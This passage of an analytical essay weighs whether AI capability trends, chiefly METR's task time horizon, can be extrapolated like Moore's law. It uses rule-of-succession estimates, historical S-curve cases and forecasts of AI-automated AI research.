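The news barely matters. But the original 70 percent had to come from somewhere, and the argument doesn't supply it.

### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the use of Moore's law as a template for AI forecasts to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and to Ray Kurzweil. In Kurzweil's version, which is close to the argument above, each technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, a new one takes over, and the sequence as a whole grows exponentially. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything".

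Recent writers more often point to failed forecasts of a slowdown. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes energy forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, while solar power kept growing at the same rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compares deep learning to Godzilla, who runs into walls and smashes through them. Shukla, who forecast a wall for scaling, concedes that a graph tends to flatten "right before the next axis gets invented".

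*Straight lines on graphs*, an essay by a METR researcher, says that most people start suspicious of AI trend lines and come to trust them only after the lines have repeatedly been more accurate than their own guesses. This seems to have happened to at least one critic. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post attacking straight-line arguments that advanced AI will arrive very early, now has a 2026 note saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

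Other critics haven't changed their minds. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from the newsletter of the AI researcher Gary Marcus, says that people who extend METR's graph commit the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but it won't keep doubling at that rate until adulthood. Fisher and Severini give a real example from the early twentieth century, when the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

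A baby's growth shows that exponential growth can end, which nobody in this debate denies. We know roughly when a baby's growth will slow because doctors have weighed millions of other babies, but there is no comparable set of earlier AIs. Forecasters who prefer S-curves have the same problem. In 2005, Theodore Modis, a longtime critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

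Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They treat an AI model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for its reasoning. As the first levels off, the second rises, and the product looks exponential for a while. Anyone who extends the line is therefore predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, and they see "no guarantee" of that. Their description would also fit Moore's law, which went through waves of density and changes of method. The two sides disagree about how often a new breakthrough arrives before the last one levels off.

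### What thirty doublings are worth

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough answer for someone who knows only how long a trend has lasted. Treat each doubling as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and start by considering every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance of another is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

and the chance of *k* more in a row is (n + 1) / (n + k + 1).

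The number of transistors on a leading chip has doubled about 30 times since 1965. Training compute also doubled about 30 times between 2010 and 2024, if each doubling took five and a half months. METR's time horizon has a shorter record. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and put GPT-4, released in 2023, at four minutes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models have now reached about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Going from four minutes to 40 hours is a 600-fold increase, or about nine doublings.

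One more doubling takes a chipmaker about two years and an AI company a few months. To compare the trends over the same length of time, the last column of the table gives the chance that each will keep its pace for two years.

| Trend | Doublings so far | Chance of one more | Chance of two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 30 | 97% | 97% |
| Training compute | 30 | 97% | 88% |
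| Time horizon since GPT-4 | 9 | 91% | 60% |

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gets a similar result from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting *s* more. The essay dates the current era of AI to 2019, so the trend has lasted seven years and has a 22 percent chance of ending within the next two. Starting with GPT-4 instead raises that chance to about 35 percent.

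These percentages wrongly treat doublings as independent trials. Many doublings depended on the same materials and methods, such as flat transistors with silicon dioxide insulators. If each method lasts ten doublings, 30 doublings amount to only three trials, and the rule gives an 80 percent chance that a fourth method will succeed.

It would be better to count obstacles. Chipmakers found substitutes for finer lines, the gate insulator and the flat transistor, but not for falling voltage. After *s* successes in *n* trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of overcoming the next obstacle at (s + 1)/(n + 2), so three successes in four give 67 percent. AI has had perhaps one such switch, when reinforcement learning made up for smaller gains from pretraining. One success in one trial also gives 67 percent, but it is much weaker evidence. Dividing the obstacles differently would also change these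 numbers.

The rule also counts a doubling as a success however long it takes. Someone who in 2016 expected the number of transistors per die to keep doubling every two years would have predicted 32-fold growth by 2026. The number grew 11-fold, so the forecast would have been almost three times too high even though exponential growth continued.

Moore's law is also a biased example, because it is famous for having lasted. Aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, each taking over when the last reached its limits. The records stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes this to a lack of economic or political will to develop anything better. If the records had kept rising, people might now cite a law of airspeed as they cite Moore's law.

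### Chips had a theory and a plan

Moore's law was supported by engineering knowledge as well as by the past trend. From 1974 engineers could use Dennard's rules to predict what they would gain by shrinking a transistor, and from 1992 roadmaps listed the problems each part of the industry had to solve. Engineers didn't know which gate insulator would replace silicon dioxide, but they knew what properties it needed and were testing several candidates. Their uncertainty was much narrower than today's uncertainty about what will drive AI in 2030.

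But the theory explained less than this suggests. It came nine years after Moore's first forecast and included no method for printing finer lines. Density also kept rising after Dennard's rules failed.

AI has a partial counterpart in scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and training data, but not its time horizon. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker lists the cause of METR's trend as an open question. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's method doesn't use a model's release date to estimate its horizon, so the exponential growth is purely an observation. The comparison with Moore's law is therefore stronger for training compute than for time horizon, because people can list and price the causes of growth in compute.

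The time it takes to find a substitute may matter even more than theory. The search for a new gate insulator took about 12 years, from the mid-1990s to 2007, and transistor counts doubled roughly six times in that period. At its recent pace, AI time horizon doubles six times in under two years. A substitute therefore has to arrive much sooner after the old method begins to fail if AI is to stay on its trend line.

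AI researchers may manage this, because a new training method doesn't require a new factory. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries behind today's models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design that nearly all language models use) in 2017, training from human feedback in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. The gaps between these shrink from seven years to two, but recent advances tend to look more important than they will later. The entry before 2010 dates from 1967, and a gap that long would end any trend that doubles every few months.

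### A design target and a test score

A chip designer knows how many transistors a chip will have before anyone makes it, but AI developers can't specify a model with a 100-hour time horizon and then build it. They train a model, and METR measures its time horizon afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that Moore's law tracks a physical quantity, while METR plots a statistical estimate, which better methods can revise.

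In practice the difference is smaller, because AI companies do try to improve at the kind of work METR measures. In *measuring is not enough anymore*, someone who wrote one of METR's tasks suspects that companies explicitly aim for higher scores on the graph, and that this drives some of the short-term progress. *Straight lines on graphs* suggests a less deliberate cause, which is that the test tasks have come to resemble the training tasks because both METR and the companies need tasks that a program can check easily.

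METR's trend line may stay straight because it describes a narrowing range of work. That would be a reason to trust the trend on METR's tasks but doubt that it applies to other work.

### Faster spending and a shorter record

AI spending is growing far faster than spending on chip research did. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of chip researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 percent a year. The cost of the largest training runs has risen 2.4-fold a year, a rate at which an 18-fold increase takes just over three years. The two figures measure different things, but no plausible correction for that would close the gap.

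This matters because the passage of time doesn't improve chips or AI models. Suppose that

capability = A × (inputs)^b

where *A* and *b* are constants. If inputs such as money, researchers and computing power grow exponentially, capability does too, and its graph against time is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the growth rate of the inputs halves, so does the slope. Chipmakers could increase research by 7 percent a year for decades. AI companies can't more than double the cost of their largest training runs every year for nearly as long.

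The usual reply is that better algorithms might make up for slower spending. *Straight lines on graphs* adds that AI is advancing so quickly that it may reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown in compute matters. Both points are reasonable for the next two years or so, but they give much less reason to trust a trend line extended to 2040.

AI's record is also short. The METR researcher counts only about 20 effective data points, too few to distinguish reliably between a change in the trend and noise. In 1965 Moore had only five, from which he forecast ten more doublings. The industry achieved nine on time, and then the pace halved. A short record can therefore support a good forecast, but it gives little warning that the trend will change.

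A short record also makes it hard to recognise an S-curve, because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. When it has reached a sixteenth of its final height, it is only 6 percent below the exponential it started on, and the uncertainty in METR's horizons is much larger than that.

Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to 15 leading models anyway, and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, had passed in June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice the height of its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve passing close to it would never have reached five hours. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out in *empiricists vs extrapolators* that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day Ge and colleagues' paper appeared. METR soon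 estimated the horizon of one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues measured errors in the time horizon itself instead of its logarithm, so the few most recent models dominated the fit and an early plateau was likely. They said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. In their fuller model, reasoning ability passes its inflection point in June 2026. According to Faisal, the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November. Ge and colleagues' dates were wrong, or at least too early, but their point about needing new breakthroughs doesn't depend on the dates.

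### AI that does AI research

Computers have long helped engineers design chips, but AI might go further and propose ideas for better AI, which could speed up progress. Extrapolating the old trend would then underestimate progress, whereas people who cite Moore's law usually worry only about overestimating it.

Moore's law gives reason for caution about AI trend lines, because each doubling required more researchers than the last. For AI trends to continue, research effort has to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* tries to account for both. Its forecasters found that their previous model left out diminishing returns to software research. They corrected this and assumed a smaller speed-up from AIs that can't yet fully automate coding. Together, these changes moved their forecast date for full coding automation about two years later.

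They also asked what would happen after AI took over AI research, if the only further gains came from AI getting better at choosing experiments. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of simulations the doublings got faster, which would send progress sharply above any straight line.

Choosing what to study is also one of the hardest abilities for developers to train. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction. So for now, AI may speed up the coding in AI research more than the choice of questions.

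### Whether AI has a roadmap

*measuring is not enough anymore* argues that METR's graph is becoming a self-fulfilling target. It quotes Carver Mead, who said in 1992 that Moore's law is about "what you're allowed to believe", and Moore, who in 2000 called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". It also cites the venture capital firm Sequoia, which said in January 2026 that the exponential trend most worth betting on was the ability of AI agents to do long tasks. Sequoia extended the trend and projected that agents would reliably do a day's expert work by 2028 and a year's by 2034.

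A reader replied that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it can't have influenced earlier models. That is right, and the chip roadmaps also came decades after the trend they supported. The same reader argued that scaling laws, unlike Moore's law, "don't depend on anyone's will". That is true of the relation between error and compute, but investors decide how much compute to buy. Fisher and Severini also observe that belief in the coming transformation creates pressure to be first.

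Even so, METR's graph is a poor substitute for a chip roadmap. The ITRS specified what makers of lenses or polishing machines needed to deliver and by when, but a supplier of transformers for a power station learns nothing useful from a forecast of 100-hour tasks. The goals AI companies announce are no more specific. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested dates such as 2027 and 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything people can), but such dates don't divide the work into parts.

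Data-centre plans and contracts for chips and electricity come closer to a roadmap. They include dates and quantities, so suppliers can invest before the demand arrives. A roadmap can make a faster pace worthwhile in the same way. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the more informative inputs to AI forecasts, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But these plans cover only compute, and companies can delay or cancel them.

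The ITRS tables used red cells to mark problems that nobody could yet solve. No public document does this for AI algorithms and data, though AI companies presumably keep such lists privately. Outsiders therefore have less warning of an obstacle than readers of the 1999 roadmap did, and less evidence that anyone is working on it.

### How to forecast an AI trend

A careful forecaster would first choose a quantity specific enough to test, such as METR's 50 percent time horizon on checkable software tasks, rather than "AI progress." *Straight lines on graphs* suggests, as a starting assumption, that different abilities improve at similar rates from very different levels. Even if that is right, forecasters can't use the software trend to predict dates for other kinds of work until someone measures the starting levels for that work.

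The next step is to list the trend's inputs and estimate when known constraints will limit them. Training runs may reach their longest practical length around 2027, and their cost can't keep rising 2.4-fold a year much beyond the early 2030s. Reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep rising indefinitely either. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, in two years it will reach about 4,000 hours, roughly two years of full-time work. If a slowdown in compute stretches the doubling time to 225 days, it will reach only about 380 hours, a tenth as much, even though progress hasn't stopped.

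The shape of the curve matters as much. Under Kokotajlo's settings, in which each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, the AI Futures model puts full coding automation in 2029. With the same METR data but steady exponential growth, the date moves to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubles every four months.

Unknown substitutes need a place in the forecast too:

chance of a stall = chance that known methods run out × chance that no substitute arrives in time

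If a forecaster thinks known methods have a 60 percent chance of running out within some period, and a substitute has a two in three chance of arriving in time, the chance of a stall is 20 percent. Many forecasters of the end of Moore's law in effect assume that no substitute will arrive in time, while someone who simply extends the trend line assumes that one will. The history of chips suggests that the chance of a substitute arriving in time is somewhere in between, but it doesn't show what that chance is for AI.

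The forecast should also have an expiry date. The AI Futures forecasters use Lindy's law as a rule of thumb and say they "wouldn't dream of confidently extrapolating this trend for thirty years". Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

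Finally, the measure has to stay usable for as long as the forecast runs. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, and Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of METR's November update that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure". Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would more or less have to give up on time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much to build and to time. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if someone measured it every six months.
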